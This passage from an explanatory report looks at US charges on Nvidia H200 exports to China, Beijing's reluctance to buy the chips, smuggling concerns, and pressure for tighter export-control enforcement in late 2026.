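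The government's income must be correspondingly small. The 25% charge on 580,000 H200s would raise about $4.4 billion, assuming a price of $30,000 each. No figure for the actual revenue was public by early December 2026.

Price does not seem to have been the main obstacle to H200 sales. Before Trump announced the H200 decision, Huang was asked whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the chip, and he replied, "We have no clue." CSIS attributes the lack of any meaningful H200 shipments to restrictions by both governments. Beijing was discouraging purchases anyway, so the lack of shipments can't show whether Harrell was right that a charge would drive buyers to Huawei.

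Beijing has been unwilling to let its companies buy American chips freely because it seems to agree with Washington that buying them creates dependence. This counts against the administration's plan, which may fail even if the administration is right about dependence, and for that very reason. It is not clear that a lower charge, or none, would have changed Beijing's mind, but it might have mattered to individual Chinese firms, which Chorzempa says still need the chips.

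### Pressure for tighter controls

By December 2026 the argument in Washington had moved from what to charge for chips to how they were reaching China without permission. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators questioning Huang on 3 December about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Smugglers avoid both the licence conditions and the charge. A higher charge on legal sales lets them undercut those sales by more, but it makes no difference for chips that no one may legally sell to China.

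Chorzempa expected tighter restrictions from both the White House and Congress, and he said the Commerce Department was also under pressure over enforcement. He noted that the department had already stopped Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which had been allowed as long as Chinese companies did not own the chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) similarly describes how a company that could not legally buy a chip could still rent time on one.

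Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security said the Commerce Department had lost technical expertise and that Congress would need to examine its enforcement, according to EconoTimes. The lost expertise is a more practical problem for export controls than a shortage of federal revenue, and neither the 15% share nor the 25% duty gives BIS more experts.

Chorzempa's forecast seems more likely to hold for Congress than for the White House. The Republican chairmen of the two House committees that questioned Huang called for export control legislation before the end of the year. But on the day of Huang's House interview, Trump said "we have to let him get back to business" and played down the restrictions on Blackwell chips, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*.
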